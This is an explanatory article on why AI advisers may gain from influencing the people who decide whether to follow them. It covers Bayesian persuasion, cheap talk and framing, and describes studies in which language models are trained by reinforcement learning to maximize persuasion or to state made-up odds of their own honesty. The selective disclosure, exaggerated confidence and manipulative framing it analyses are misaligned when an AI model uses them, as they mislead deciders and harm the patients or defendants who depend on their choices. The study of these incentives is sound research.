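# Incentives for AI advisers to influence the people who decide whether to rely on them

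## An AI that advises and a person who decides

Many AI systems give a recommendation, a prediction or an explanation to a person, who then decides what to do. Radiologists, judges, programmers and people who ask chatbots for advice all use AI this way. In each case, the AI system is the *adviser* and the person is the *decider*.

Engineers usually judge an adviser by how often it is right, but the outcome for a patient or defendant depends on the decider's choice. If the adviser's score also depends on that choice, better advice will raise the score, but so can anything else that makes the decider more willing to follow the advice, such as a more confident tone, a selective explanation or an omitted fact. The adviser then has an *incentive to influence* the decider. Whether this helps people decide or effectively makes the decision for them depends on what the designers reward and what the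 adviser can change.

### A radiologist and an alert

In some German breast-cancer screening, software advises a radiologist, who decides whether to act on the advice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 screening sites where radiologists could switch on software from the German company Vara. The radiologist reads the X-ray images first. If she finds nothing suspicious but the software rates the same images as highly suspicious, an alert appears and marks the region. She then looks again and accepts or rejects the suggestion. Among 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with the software, the alert appeared in 2,233 examinations and radiologists accepted it in 1,077, a little under half. Those acceptances led to 204 cancer diagnoses. These figures don't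 show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts also marked a cancer.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. The study was observational, with radiologists choosing case by case whether to use the software, and some of its authors work for Vara.

The radiologist makes the final decision on every alert. In a different design, the software decides some cases itself and passes only the rest to a person. The German software also tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, though radiologists still read those images. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if the software had closed those cases by itself, leaving radiologists fewer than half of the examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's.

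Machine-learning researchers call this design *learning to defer*. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Madras and colleagues presented it in 2018 as a way to make people and software together more accurate and fair. Mozannar and Sontag then showed in 2020, by the same account, how to train the predictor jointly with a *rejector*, the component that passes a case to a human expert. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) states that the ideal rejector hands over a case exactly when the person's chance of being right exceeds the probability that the best possible predictor gives to its own top answer. Online platforms use this design to moderate content: software removes the obvious violations and people judge the ambiguous posts. Moderators decide those posts without advice, so the software has no recommendation to persuade them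 to accept.

Deferral relies on the rejector to identify the cases where the person is better. Nalisnick and colleagues show that it cannot do so fully when the person uses information the system does not observe, such as what a doctor knows from treating a patient for years. Advice leaves the choice with the person who has that information, so the outcome depends on how she responds to the advice.

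### Acceptance, reliance and calibration

*Acceptance* means that the decider follows the advice in a given case, and the *acceptance rate* is how often this happens. *Reliance* is the decider's tendency to follow the adviser over many cases. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that this setting comes from older research on human advice, where the two roles were called "judge" and "advisor".

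Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 empirical papers and argue for measuring reliance, which is a behaviour, separately from trust, which is an attitude. The two can differ in practice. In the pilot experiment reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, count only the cases in which adviser and decider disagree, so a radiologist who has already found a tumour does not rely on software that finds it too.

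*Overreliance* means following advice that is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. On those, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers simulated the product and chose its error rate, so the numbers do not carry over to any real clinic, but they show how much a credible adviser can mislead even experts.

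*Underreliance* means rejecting advice that is right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes what looks like an example, a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Doctors with access to a large language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access missed most of the possible gain, although it isn't clear from the scores which good advice they saw and rejected.

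Guo and colleagues object to definitions that judge each case by whether the advice turned out right, because following an adviser that is usually right is sensible even when it is wrong. They would compare the decider's overall level of reliance with that of an ideally rational person who sees the same information, and treat the failure to tell good advice from bad as a separate source of loss. The case-by-case definition is still the common one, but separating these two sources of loss matters for the arithmetic below.

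An adviser is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are right. Calibrated advice can still be useless. About 6.2 of every 1,000 women in the German study had breast cancer, so a program that gave every woman a probability of 0.62% would be calibrated across the group but useless to each of them. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore define calibration relative to a way of sorting cases into groups. An adviser's probabilities are more informative when they match the true frequencies within finer groups.

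### What acceptance is worth

Suppose the decider follows the adviser in a share *a* of cases, and whether she follows has nothing to do with whether the advice is right. *Team accuracy*, the share of final decisions that are correct, is then

team accuracy = *a* × (adviser's accuracy) + (1 − *a*) × (decider's accuracy).

If an adviser is right 80% of the time, a decider is right 70% of the time on her own, and she accepts its advice half the time (*a* = 0.5), the team is right 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 70% = 75% of the time. Improving the adviser's accuracy to 85% raises the team's to 77.5%. Persuading her to accept the original adviser's advice 90% of the time raises it to 79%, so persuasion can increase the team's accuracy more than improving the adviser does.

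The result depends on how much accuracy and acceptance each change. One more percentage point of adviser accuracy adds half a point to the team's score, because the decider follows the advice half the time. One more point of acceptance adds only a tenth of a point, because the adviser is only ten points more accurate than the decider. Persuasion raises the score more in the example because acceptance rises by 40 points and accuracy by only 5. The adviser's accuracy would have to reach 88% to have the same effect. Such unequal changes are plausible. Improving diagnostic accuracy by a few points may require new data and a new model, while changing the wording or display may shift acceptance a lot with little effort.

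In another class of cases, the adviser might be right only 60% of the time. The decider would be more accurate than the adviser in these cases, so accepting its advice more often would lower the team's score.

| Acceptance rate | Team accuracy, adviser right 80% of the time | Team accuracy, adviser right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 79% | 61% |

An adviser scored on team accuracy should lower acceptance of its advice in the cases where it is right only 60% of the time, for instance by stating its doubt or keeping silent. An adviser scored on the acceptance rate gains from raising acceptance everywhere. If the 60% cases and the 80% cases are equally common, a decider who follows 90% of all advice is right 70% of the time, the same as she would be alone. If the adviser's influence helps her tell the two kinds of case apart, so that she follows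 90% of the advice in the 80% cases and 10% in the 60% cases, she is right 74% of the time.

Real deciders discriminate somewhat. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a fuller formula, with one rate for adopting contrary advice that is right (*H*) and another for adopting contrary advice that is wrong (*F*). If *p* is the adviser's accuracy and *d* the decider's,

team accuracy = *dp* + *d*(1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *d*)*pH*.

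The terms cover the cases where both are right, where the decider rightly rejects bad advice, and where she drops a wrong view for good advice. If *H* and *F* both equal *a*, the expression reduces to the simple formula. Across ten datasets, from skin-cancer diagnosis to the detection of faked videos, Berger and colleagues found that people adopted contrary advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, a decider who is right 70% of the time alone would be right about 75.4% of the time with the 80% adviser and 70.5% with the 60% adviser. Always following the advice would give her 80% and 60%, so her limited discernment helps her with the weak adviser, but she would do better to follow the strong one every time.

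The datasets include both situations. Software that detected fake hotel reviews was right 87% of the time, compared with 51% for people, so accepting more of its advice would have helped. When judging the sentiment of book reviews, people scored 88% and the software 84%, so people needed to get better at telling good advice from bad.

### Raising acceptance in a working clinic

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has deliberately raised clinicians' acceptance of an AI's advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 39,849 patient visits there. A language model checked clinicians' notes and issued a red alert when it found a serious problem. Clinicians had to acknowledge the alert but did not have to change anything. Managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's final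 rating was still red. In the first month, this rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts than among colleagues from whom the alerts were hidden.

Penda's staff reviewed the alerts, judged them generally good, and concluded that the problem was clinicians not acting on them enough. They appointed peer champions, coached individuals and showed clinicians how their rates compared with those of their peers. The "left in red" rate fell substantially and the tool's effect grew, though some of that growth may have come from clinicians getting used to the tool and from technical fixes in the first month. Independent physicians judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' own reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded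 the study and took part in the analysis.

In this case people did the persuading, after checking that the advice was worth following. But the rate they tracked doesn't reflect whether the advice was right, because it falls just as much when a clinician gives in to a mistaken alert as when she corrects a real mistake.

### Three objectives

Whether an adviser gains from acceptance, and in which cases, depends on what its designers score.

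An adviser has an *outside goal* if its score depends on which action the decider takes, regardless of how that action affects her or her patients. For example, a diagnostic system might score higher whenever the doctor orders a follow-up scan, because its owner earns a fee for each one. Accurate advice would then raise its score only to the extent that it leads to scans.

An adviser's incentive is the *team's result* if it is scored on the quality of the final decision, sometimes with a deduction for the decider's time. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues trained classifiers this way in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020). They modelled a decider who accepts a recommendation when the classifier's stated confidence passes a threshold and otherwise solves the case herself. If she is always right when she does so, and the score deducts half a unit for her effort and one unit for each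 mistake, the threshold is 75%. Errors below the threshold do no harm because she ignores the advice there, so a classifier can help the team more by being reliable above it than by being accurate overall.

In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) train an AI adviser with an objective that includes a statistical model of when the individual decider accepts advice. The adviser learns to give advice that is both accurate and "inherently convincing", and to withhold advice that it predicts will do harm. In simulations, it added more value than conventional advisers.

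A team objective still depends on how designers measure the result. When Bansal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict deaths in hospital, the expected team utility they optimized rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while the utility of the simulated decisions fell from 0.800 to 0.765. Even a perfect measure of the final decision does not depend on how the decider reached it. In the 80% cases, an adviser that persuades the decider by exaggerating its confidence gets the same score as one that does so with good evidence.

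An adviser scored on how often the decider follows its advice has *acceptance itself* as its objective. Penda's model would have this objective if engineers trained it to minimize the "left in red" rate. Such an adviser gains as much from persuading the decider in the 60% cases as in the 80% cases. It can also gain by recommending what the decider was going to do anyway, which doesn't improve the decision.

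### Incentives without intentions

An incentive in this sense comes from the system's objective and training, and does not imply intention. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour increases the reward a system receives in training. *Reinforcement learning*, a common way to train advisers built on language models, makes outputs that earned a high numerical reward more likely. Suppose some of an adviser's answers sound more certain than others, and deciders accept those more often. If acceptance earns the reward, training will make answers that sound certain more frequent, even if nothing inside the system represents the decider or her beliefs. Carroll and colleagues treat intent separately, and it is one of the points on which definitions of manipulation differ.

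*Agent Incentives* (2021) shows how to find incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. An adviser has an incentive to control something if a path runs from the adviser's output, through that thing, to the adviser's score. With any of the three objectives above, a path runs from the advice through the decider's choice to the score. If a classifier's score only compares its predictions with known diagnoses, the path bypasses the decider, so the objective gives no reason to influence her. Carroll and colleagues point out that the training data may still teach persuasive habits, because language models learn from text in which people manipulate one another.

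A system may also fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data or training to find the rewarded behaviour. The incentive is weak if the system's output has little influence on people. It can be stronger if the system is scored on its total over many cases, because an adviser can then raise that total by building credibility early. In the mammogram experiment, the ten correct suggestions at the start built credibility.

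## An adviser with its own goal: the Bayesian persuasion game

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves that an adviser with an outside goal, such as a fee for each scan the decider orders, can influence her even when she knows that goal, knows exactly how the adviser selects what to tell her, and reasons without error. She can still take the action the adviser favours twice as often as she would if she knew the truth.

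### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow use the example of a criminal court. The prosecutor wants convictions, while the judge wants just verdicts and considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without evidence the judge acquits everyone.

The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result. If his investigation always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. He gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation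 to get convictions.

### An adviser that gains from acceptance

The same game works with an AI adviser in the prosecutor's place. Suppose the adviser recommends for or against each proposal a hospital considers for buying equipment. The company that runs the adviser earns a commission on every purchase, so the adviser scores 1 when the decider accepts and 0 when she rejects. A proposal is right for the hospital with probability 0.3, and the adviser can tell which ones are right. The decider scores 1 for accepting a right proposal or rejecting a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. She therefore accepts whenever the probability that the proposal is right is at least 0.5.

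The adviser's *information policy* is its rule for what to show in each situation. Here the policy consists of two numbers, the share of right proposals the adviser recommends and the share of wrong proposals it recommends. *Commitment* means the adviser must follow its policy and the decider knows the policy in advance.

Recommending every right proposal raises acceptance and also makes a recommendation more credible, so the best policy includes all of them. Let *q* be the share of wrong proposals that the adviser recommends as well. By Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence,

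probability that a recommended proposal is right = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

This is at least 0.5 when 0.7*q* is at most 0.3, or equivalently when *q* is at most 3/7. Up to that limit she accepts every recommendation, and the acceptance rate is 0.3 + 0.7*q*. The adviser therefore does best at *q* = 3/7, where she accepts 60% of all proposals.

| Share of wrong proposals recommended (*q*) | Chance that a recommended proposal is right | Acceptance rate | Decider correct |
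|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full disclosure) | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 1/5 | 68% | 44% | 86% |
| 3/7 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 1/2 | 46% | 0% | 70% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 70% |

Out of 100 proposals, the adviser's best policy is to recommend the 30 right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. The decider accepts all 60 and correctly rejects the other 40, so she is right 70 times. She would also have been right 70 times if she had ignored the adviser and rejected everything.

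Her beliefs are perfectly calibrated. After a recommendation, she thinks the proposal has a 50% chance of being right, and half of the recommended proposals are right. After advice against, she is certain that the proposal is wrong, and it always is. A calibration check would therefore not reveal a problem with this adviser, even though half of the proposals she accepts are wrong and accepting them is overreliance.

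The decider does no better than if she rejected everything, because the adviser's best policy recommends wrong proposals up to the point where she is indifferent between accepting and rejecting a recommended one. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that, under the adviser's best policy, advice that leaves the decider uncertain also leaves her effectively indifferent between two actions. When she takes the action that is worst for the adviser, she is certain to be right.

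A decider with more to lose from a bad purchase would set a higher threshold, and the highest acceptance rate the adviser can achieve is the prior probability that a proposal is right divided by that threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the adviser can recommend only one in seven of the wrong proposals, and acceptance falls to 40%. The decider would gain by overstating her threshold. If she could bind herself to accept only at 0.9 when her real stakes justified 0.5, she would decide correctly about 97% of the time under the adviser's best policy. But she would then have to refuse a recommendation with a 60% chance of being right, even though accepting it would be better for her.

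### The general solution

The same method works for any payoffs. Let *μ* be the decider's belief that the proposal is right, and *v*(*μ*) the adviser's expected score when she holds that belief and acts on it. Advice can raise or lower her belief in a given case, but a rational decider's beliefs must average out to the belief she started with, *μ*₀. In the example, a belief of 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in 40% averages to 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that rationality imposes no other limit: for every spread of beliefs with the right average, some information policy produces it. The adviser's best score is therefore

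*V*(*μ*₀) = the maximum of E[*v*(*μ*)], over all spreads of beliefs with E[*μ*] = *μ*₀,

where E means the average.

A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph of *v*, for beliefs from 0 to 1, traces the *concave envelope* of *v*. Its height at the starting belief is the best score the adviser can get. In the example, *v* is 0 below a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there on. The string therefore rises in a straight line from height 0 at belief 0 to height 1 at belief 0.5, and its height at the starting belief of 0.3 is 0.6. The best policy produces the beliefs at the two ends of this line, 0 and 0.5.

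The shape of the curve also determines how much the adviser should reveal. Full disclosure is best if the curve bends upward everywhere, and revealing nothing is best if it bends downward everywhere. An adviser scored on whether the final decision is correct has a V-shaped curve, because it scores well when the decider is sure either way, so it should tell her everything. An adviser scored in direct proportion to her belief has a straight line, and no policy can raise its average score. The commission-earning adviser can raise its average score because the decider's choice is yes or no. Evidence against a proposal she was already going to reject doesn't lower the adviser's score, while evidence that lifts her belief just over the threshold raises it by a full point.

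### If the adviser can change its mind

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the adviser cannot distort or conceal what its investigation finds. Without that assumption, the adviser could say anything after examining a proposal. The 3/7 policy requires it to advise against four of every seven wrong proposals, but each time it would score higher by recommending the proposal. If it recommends everything, a recommendation carries no information, so the decider's belief stays at 0.3 and she rejects every proposal.

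No other set of messages would help the adviser. If two messages led to different acceptance rates, it would always send the one with the higher rate, so all the messages it sends must have the same rate. Because her beliefs average to 0.3, at least one message must leave her belief below 0.5. She rejects after that message, so the acceptance rate is zero for all of them.

Economists call this kind of communication *cheap talk*, because the speaker can send any message without penalty and isn't bound by it. Crawford and Sobel gave the classic analysis in 1982. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica (2019) explains that the persuasion game differs from cheap talk because the adviser can commit. Cheap talk can still carry useful information when the adviser and decider share some interests. But the adviser here gains from acceptance whatever the truth is, so the decider has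 no reason to listen.

Commitment thus raises the acceptance rate from zero to 60%, while the decider is right 70% of the time in both games. Binding an adviser to a known rule does not necessarily protect the person it advises. In this example, the adviser gets the whole benefit because it also chooses the rule.

### Evidence the decider can check

Sometimes an adviser can withhold evidence, such as a signed inspection report, but cannot forge it. In separate 1981 papers, Grossman and Milgrom argued that this leads towards full disclosure. An adviser with the strongest possible evidence shows it, because silence would make the case look average. Silence then suggests weaker evidence, so an adviser with the next-strongest evidence also gains by showing it. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until the adviser stays silent only in the worst cases. In the hospital example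 it takes one step. The adviser proves every right proposal right, so the decider treats silence as a sign that a proposal is wrong, and she accepts 30% of proposals without making a mistake.

The argument relies on the decider knowing that the adviser has evidence to show. Suppose 70% of proposals are right and the adviser has a report on only half of them. If it shows the favourable reports and hides the unfavourable ones, 54% of the proposals shown without a report are right, so the decider accepts those too. She is then right 70% of the time, compared with 85% if the adviser had also shown the unfavourable reports.

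The company can also get around the argument without hiding anything, by deciding how much the adviser finds out. If it orders an inspection that passes every right proposal and three in seven wrong ones, the adviser can show every result and the decider will still accept 60% of proposals. Kamenica reports a general proof that a game in which the adviser publicly chooses how much to learn, and then shows whatever verifiable results it likes, has the same outcomes as the game with full commitment. A duty to disclose is therefore only as useful to the decider as the tests behind it. The United States Supreme Court imposed such a duty on prosecutors in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), which requires them to reveal evidence that favours the accused. Kamenica cites this rule as a reason to think that the persuasion game fits a real courtroom.

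### Whether a frozen model is committed

Commitment can also come from sources other than a promise. Kamenica gives the example of a school that grades many students by a publicly known policy. Employers know what share of students gets each grade and how grades relate to ability, so the school can choose coarse grades that help its weaker students find jobs. This works even though the school can observe each student's ability. An adviser that faces one decider after another may also keep to a policy to protect its reputation.

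A frozen AI model, meaning one its developer has stopped changing, resembles the school. It applies the same rule to every case, possibly with some randomness, and it cannot drop the rule when a particular proposal turns out to be wrong. If the developer publishes that the model recommends all right proposals and 3/7 (about 43%) of wrong ones, the decider has the numbers she needs for Bayes's rule. On this reading, the frozen model is committed to a policy its developer chose earlier, by training the model and setting the threshold at which it recommends. A developer who earns commissions has a reason to choose 3/7 as the share of wrong proposals the model recommends.

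Published error rates are enough only if the decider also knows how often proposals are right in her own hospital. If 20% of proposals there are right instead of 30%, the same model's recommendations are right only 37% of the time, and she should reject them all. If she assumes 30% and accepts them, she will be right 66% of the time, compared with 80% if she rejects every proposal. An update to the model can mislead her in a similar way, because the old error rates may no longer describe it.

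Many chatbots are further from commitment than this. They answer questions for which nobody has measured their error rate, and their developers replace them with new versions. On such questions, a fully rational decider with no other reason to trust a self-interested adviser would treat its answer as cheap talk. People who follow the answer anyway must be responding to something that the rational-decider model leaves out.

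### Real deciders and the wording of advice

*On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design* (Tang and Ho, 2021) tested whether people respond to advice as the theory assumes. The researchers recruited 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked each one 20 questions about two urns, X and Y, filled with red and blue balls in stated proportions. A computer picked an urn, drew a ball from it and showed the worker the colour. The worker then guessed the urn and earned three cents for a correct guess. Urn X corresponds to a right proposal and a red ball to a recommendation. The chance of urn X before the draw was 0.4 for about half of the workers and 0.2 for the others. The researchers varied the mix of balls to set the correct probability of X after a red ball at values from 0.2 to 0.9.

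A Bayesian decider would switch from Y to X when the probability of X reached 0.5, and the starting chance would make no further difference. Among the workers, however, the share who chose X rose gradually as its probability increased, and the two groups chose differently even when the correct probability was the same. A model with noisy choices and distorted beliefs had less than half the prediction error of a model with Bayesian workers.

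Because people switch gradually, a self-interested adviser does best by being more selective than in the theory. Many people refuse a recommendation that has exactly a 50% chance of being right. In the group that started at 0.4, people chose X most often when recommendations were right between 60% and 70% of the time. To reach that level, the adviser can recommend only about 29% to 44% of wrong proposals, whereas the theory's optimum is 67%. The urn task gave people all the odds, though, and a hospital manager rarely has them.

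The wording of advice can also change a belief without conveying any evidence. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds this effect to the persuasion game as *framing*. A framing is a message that is the same whatever the truth is, such as a clothing brand's slogan, and that shifts the decider's initial belief. The adviser then sends its recommendations, and the decider uses them to update the shifted belief by Bayes's rule.

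In the original game, a rational decider with correct beliefs can always do at least as well as she would without an adviser, but framing removes this guarantee. Suppose a confident introduction makes her think that 40% of the hospital's proposals are right, when the true share is still 30%. She will now accept recommendations even if the adviser recommends every right proposal and two-thirds of the wrong ones. Acceptance rises to 77%, and she is right only 53% of the time, compared with 70% if she rejected everything.

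Dütting and colleagues also show that framing is hard to exploit when the adviser cannot adjust its recommendations to match. With the 3/7 policy fixed, the decider rejects everything if her starting belief is 0.29 but accepts 60% of proposals if it is 0.30, so a slight misjudgement of the audience can eliminate the adviser's entire gain. These jumps disappear if the adviser chooses the framing and the policy together. The researchers used language models in an advertising case study to write slogans and estimate what readers would believe after seeing them. They describe their evidence on the accuracy of those estimates as preliminary.

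### A second source of advice

Suppose the hospital's decider can also ask an independent reviewer who is right 80% of the time and has nothing to gain. The adviser doesn't know what the reviewer will say. Under the adviser's new best policy, given by the string construction, it makes either a strong or a weak recommendation. A strong one raises the decider's belief to 0.8, so she accepts even if the reviewer disagrees. A weak one leaves her belief at 0.2, so she accepts only if the reviewer approves. The acceptance rate falls from 60% to about 43%, and she is right 80% of the time. She would be right just as often with the reviewer alone, so the adviser's information still doesn't help her.

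*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies a less suspicious decider, who has to estimate a number. She averages her own estimate with the recommendations she receives, weighting each by how much she trusts it, and does not ask why the adviser recommends what it does. She may also consult a personal AI assistant, whose answer the adviser can predict because anyone can ask the same product the same question.

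For example, suppose her own estimate is 100, the assistant's answer would also be 100, and the adviser scores best if she settles on 110. She averages the numbers she has. If she never consults the assistant, the adviser should recommend 120. If she always does, it should recommend 130. She settles on 110 in both cases, so the second opinion only makes the adviser exaggerate more. If she consults the assistant 60% of the time, the adviser's best recommendation is 124, and she settles on 112 without the assistant and 108 with it.

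The adviser cannot eliminate this error, because it must choose one recommendation before it knows whether she will consult the assistant. With these weights, its loss is greatest when she does so in 60% of cases. In general, the loss peaks at a probability of 1 − 1/(*t* + 2), where *t* is the assistant's weight relative to the combined weight of the adviser and her own estimate. A decider who takes recommendations at face value is therefore harder to steer when her habits are unpredictable than when she always checks with the same assistant.

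In an experiment, Liu and Sinchaisri asked 69 people to forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. The researchers wrote the advice beforehand and presented it as coming from the city's AI system or from a personal AI. Participants who saw both gave their own first estimate about a third of the weight. When participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice, some didn't try and others failed, so consultation was uncertain in practice too. The researchers also shifted the city system's recommendation to cancel the personal AI's error, which made the final forecasts more accurate on average. They were aiming for the true answer, but an adviser could use the same correction to steer people towards any other number.

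### Language models in the adviser's role

The theory describes what an ideal adviser would do, and researchers have begun to test how well language models do this. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) tested seven models as advisers on 475 disputed claims from four collections of human arguments and debates. Each adviser tried to win support for a claim in either one round of persuasion or three. A second, fixed language model acted as the decider and gave its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The persuasion gain is the rise in that score.

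| Adviser model | Gain after one round | Gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

A single message barely moved the decider, but the strongest adviser moved it by more than a point over three rounds. All seven advisers date from 2024 or early 2025, so the table doesn't show how persuasive the newest models are.

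Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with the persuasion gain as its reward. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. The gain also rose against deciders that were not used in training, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 against Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.87 against Qwen2.5-7B. The reward depended only on the decider's final position, so a false statement that worked would have earned as much as a true one, even though Cheng and You describe their framework as one of truthful persuasion.

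These experiments may match the persuasion game only loosely. The adviser was not bound by a policy when it wrote its messages, which is closer to cheap talk. The choice of decider also mattered much more than the training did. Before any training, a single message from the small model moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points and Llama-3.1-8B by about zero. A Bayesian decider's beliefs would not rise on average, so part of the gain may come from some models' readiness to agree with whatever they read. Forty-five people reviewed 149 of the conversations, and their ratings indicated that the decider's changes of position were mostly reasonable in direction and size. However, they were judging a model's reactions, and nobody tried to persuade them.

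*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deals with the missing commitment by having the adviser describe its own honesty as part of the message. A car seller might tell the buyer to assume that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance he is lying about it. If she believes this and thought beforehand that the car had at least a 44% chance of being good, then by Bayes's rule she should buy it. But nothing enforces the statement, and the adviser picks the odds that make acceptance most likely. The cheap-talk argument therefore implies that she should ignore the odds along with the rest of the pitch.

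He and colleagues tested eight advisers on 100 everyday scenarios, with language models playing the decider, and counted how often the decider accepted. When the advisers were given the decider's prior beliefs and payoffs, GPT-5 succeeded 98% of the time with a message that stated its odds of honesty and worked through the calculation, and 63% of the time with a simple appeal to the decider's preferences. DeepSeek-V3.1's rates were 98% and 58%. The advantage over the simple appeal was smaller when the advisers had to work out the beliefs and payoffs themselves. DeepSeek-V3.1 then succeeded 87% of the time with the calculation, 96% with the same reasoning in everyday language and 84% with the simple appeal.

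Training had a large effect here as well. The researchers fine-tuned small models to imitate DeepSeek-V3.1, using about 1,700 of its successful attempts. This raised the success rate of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, from 51% to 95% with the calculation-style message.

He and colleagues gave deciders three versions of the message to test whether they were persuaded by the reasoning or by its appearance. Among deciders with instructions about Bayesian persuasion, 80% accepted when the calculation was correct, 56% when it contained errors and 75% when it was irrelevant to the decision. The drop for wrong calculations suggests that the deciders did some checking. The small difference between correct and irrelevant calculations suggests that much of the effect came from the authority that mathematics gave the message. In a separate blind comparison, 25 AI researchers preferred the messages built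 on Bayesian persuasion 63% of the time, and some said the calculations inspired trust even when they had not fully checked them.

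## Risk scores for judges who may overrule them

The adviser in the persuasion game gains when its advice is accepted, whether or not the advice is good. A designer who wants only good decisions can also have a reason to get advice accepted more often, if people tend to overrule advice that is better than their own judgment. Research on bail suggests that many judges overrule such advice.

### How 62 judges compared with an algorithm

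After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant stays in jail or goes free until the trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 such cases, which 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 on the new-arrest scale, about 16% of cases, and some form of release for everyone else. The judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations. The advice still influenced them, as release rates fell by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

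By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. But a judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer people, so raw misconduct rates would reflect her leniency as well as her skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared her results with those of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

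Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's near-random assignment of judges to defendants arrested at the same time and place. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, and the most lenient judges released almost everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released should be close to the rate if the whole group were freed. The researchers fitted a line through the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

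On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and at least 87% did under a more cautious extrapolation. An estimated 69% did worse than a random choice of whom to release, though that figure is less precise. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The misconduct rate among the people they released was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released.

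The other 10% beat the algorithm. The estimates were too noisy to identify individual judges reliably, but the researchers could divide them into a probably better and a probably worse group. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the facts it used in nearly the same way. They differed in how they used facts the algorithm lacked. The worse group was less likely to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither predicts misconduct well. The worse group also reacted to unrelated events. Its release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts following a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, whereas the better group's rates hardly changed.

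In a survey about setting cash bail, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Years of experience, political affiliation and having a law degree made no statistically significant difference.

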